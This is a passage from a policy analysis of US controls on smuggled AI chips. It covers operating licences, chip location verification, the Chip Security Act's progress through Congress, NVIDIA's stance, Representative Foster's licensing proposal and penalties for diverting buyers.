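This works only if the licence check is in the chip before the diversion. A manufacturer could add it to existing chips through a firmware update, but a smuggler would not install it. The chip must also refuse altered firmware and older versions without the check. Even then, the holder might attack the hardware, for example by disturbing the power supply as the chip verifies a licence. An operating licence would give smugglers a new reason to attack chips.

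RAND also proposed "fixed sets", which limit which other chips a chip can communicate with. If each chip in Johor could work only with chips from the same data centre, the 64 could still work together in Shenzhen, but the holder couldn't combine them with other smuggled chips in a larger cluster. This limit needs no renewal, so it still applies if the chips go silent.

### Outages, attackers and distrust

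A chip stops working when its operating licence lapses, whereas a lapsed credential only stops it from attesting. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that shutting down chips this way could endanger lives if they ran health care or critical infrastructure. A chip could instead slow to a tenth of its speed, which would keep essential services going at some level. At that speed, the 64 chips in Shenzhen would do the work of about six.

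The Center also fears that attackers could use the mechanism to disable chips on a large scale. The licence design above limits this danger because the issuer can only grant permission and never orders a chip to switch off. An attacker who took the issuer offline would stop all renewals, but operators would have at least a week before any chip's allowance ran out, given a 14-day allowance renewed weekly.

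If an attacker stole the issuer's signing key, they could license every diverted chip. The manufacturer could replace the key through a firmware update, but holders of diverted chips would refuse the update and keep using licences signed with the stolen key. Requiring signatures from several separately guarded keys would make this attack harder.

A flaw in the firmware is harder to guard against. The Center cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the access mechanism the next year, and only one commercial phone used the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that ping-based location verification needs no new hardware, cannot read anyone's data and cannot disable a chip. A licence in firmware would also need no new hardware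 and be unable to read anyone's data, but its purpose would be to disable the chip.

Foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that needs continued American permission to run. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that in 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under ITAR, the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing "ITAR-free" satellites without American components. He is arguing against location tracking and other proposed chip restrictions, but an operating licence would give buyers a stronger reason to buy chips from other countries.

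He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. US export controls already restrict the competition there, so these shipments are weak evidence of what a buyer in Malaysia would choose.

Supporters of location verification answer that it lets the United States sell to countries it would otherwise have to restrict. This argument is stronger for operating licences, because a government that expects diverted chips to stop working can risk approving more exports. The buyer still has to trust the issuer not to withhold licences in a trade dispute. Anonymous renewal would help, because an issuer that can't tell one operator's chips from another's finds it harder to cut off a single company, though network addresses might still identify the company.

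### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the bill closest to becoming law, would require a way to locate chips but would not make their operation depend on where they are. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. On June 28, 2026, Huizenga offered a revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

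Under this text, the Secretary of Commerce would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". Permitted mechanisms include periodic on-site audits, ping-based location verification, and periodic statements by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. The text calls these statements attestations, but no chip signs them. The Secretary could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, but the Act would not itself mandate location verification that needed physical changes to the hardware.

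The reporting duty has changed in a way that affects chips that stop replying. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the 2025 version required exporters to notify BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in an unauthorised place or that someone had tampered with its security mechanism. A chip's silence alone would not clearly have met that test.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The exporter first gets a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This wording seems to cover a chip that never responds, because the mechanism cannot confirm anything about it. Huizenga's June text weakens the reporting duty to one that the final rule "may include."

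The June text would also allow the Secretary to keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. Anonymous reports couldn't keep such a record up to date, so the Act fits identifiable attestation better.

The supporters' assurances and the limits of the Act both rest on one clause, under which nothing in the Act may be construed to direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only inside a permitted area. An operating licence tied to location would do much the same, so the Act would not direct the Secretary to require one.

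The Act's kill-switch clause restricts how the Act may be read and does not ban kill switches in general, so the Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates it in claiming that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. Another provision says the Act does not affect the Secretary's other enforcement powers. Whether those powers would cover operating licences is a separate legal question.

Critics had more reason to worry about the 2025 version. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, its Senate text directed the Departments of Commerce and Defense to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. The June text still calls for studies of how to prevent unauthorised use, but the clause on functionality applies to those studies too.

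As of December 3, 2026, the Act was not law. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Lawmakers then circulated revised language from several chip bills, including this one, for the final defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

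The expected cost to the government is small. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that BIS would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The office expects BIS to deny more export licences as a result, but very few more people or companies to face penalties.

### What industry accepts

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Transformer, it had joined other trade associations in July 2025 in asking for a full review of feasibility and standards first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund objects that the associations want proof at global scale while opposing the deployment that could provide it. It also notes that sites without network connections could comply through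 audits.

NVIDIA has been less negative in private, according to Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the Act. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him they could implement the tracking measures. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account. In October 2026, the company had called the known diversion of controlled products insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae (2026).

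The Fleet Intelligence requirement therefore marks a change in NVIDIA's public position. The company also signalled openness to government limits on chip exports to US adversaries, which a Reuters explainer in The Standard calls a notable shift. But NVIDIA has accepted only checks that leave the chip running. It has publicly argued against kill switches, and its representatives' reported comments to Foster were about tracking, not operating licences.

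### Foster's licensing proposal

Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act. Before the Act was introduced, he told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from booting without a proper export licence. The Act included only the tracking. In November 2026, he announced that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

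The effect in Shenzhen would depend on what "connect" means in the final text. If the chip checks its licence only before joining the internet, a smuggler could still train models on a closed network. If it checks before communicating with other chips, each of the 64 chips could still compute alone, but the holder couldn't use them together to train a large model. A check at boot, as in Foster's earlier plan, would stop an unlicensed chip entirely, but a chip that never restarted would avoid the check unless its running time were also limited.

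### Penalties for the buyer

The regulator can also act against the people who diverted the chips. A company that loses access to future exports can keep running the chips it has, but it can't easily buy more. To cut off that access, the regulator has to identify the buyer or reseller, not each chip, so a shortfall traced to one operator may be enough to open an investigation.

BIS gained more leverage over buyers in Southeast Asia in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a rule in force since November 19 requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related companies. Many operators in Johor therefore depend on BIS for every new shipment.

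Lau and colleagues report that on November 23 Commerce also added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company under investigation for suspected smuggling. Exporters need a licence to supply listed companies, but a listing does nothing to the chips a company already has.

The threat works best against a company that expects to keep buying. Let $G$ be what an operator gains by selling chips illegally, $V$ what it would lose if BIS cut it off, and $p$ the probability that BIS finds out. The sale is a bad bet if

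$$pV > G .$$

If the operator in Johor would gain $1 million from selling the 64 chips and lose $20 million without new supplies, a detection rate above 5% should deter it. For a shell company, $V$ is close to zero. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the proposals for return requests and inspections, told Transformer that smugglers often import chips through such companies in a third country, relabel them and ship them to China, and that the companies then disappear. The threat of losing future licences would not deter such a company at any realistic detection rate.

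Prosecutors can still pursue the people who diverted the chip. On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending GPU servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

Penalties can also cover chips that never leave Singapore, whose location-based operating licences would keep renewing. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Operators that already serve such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold equals about 750 H100s, counted across linked data centres. If the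 64 chips were H100s, renting all of them to a Chinese company would reach only about a twelfth of that threshold.
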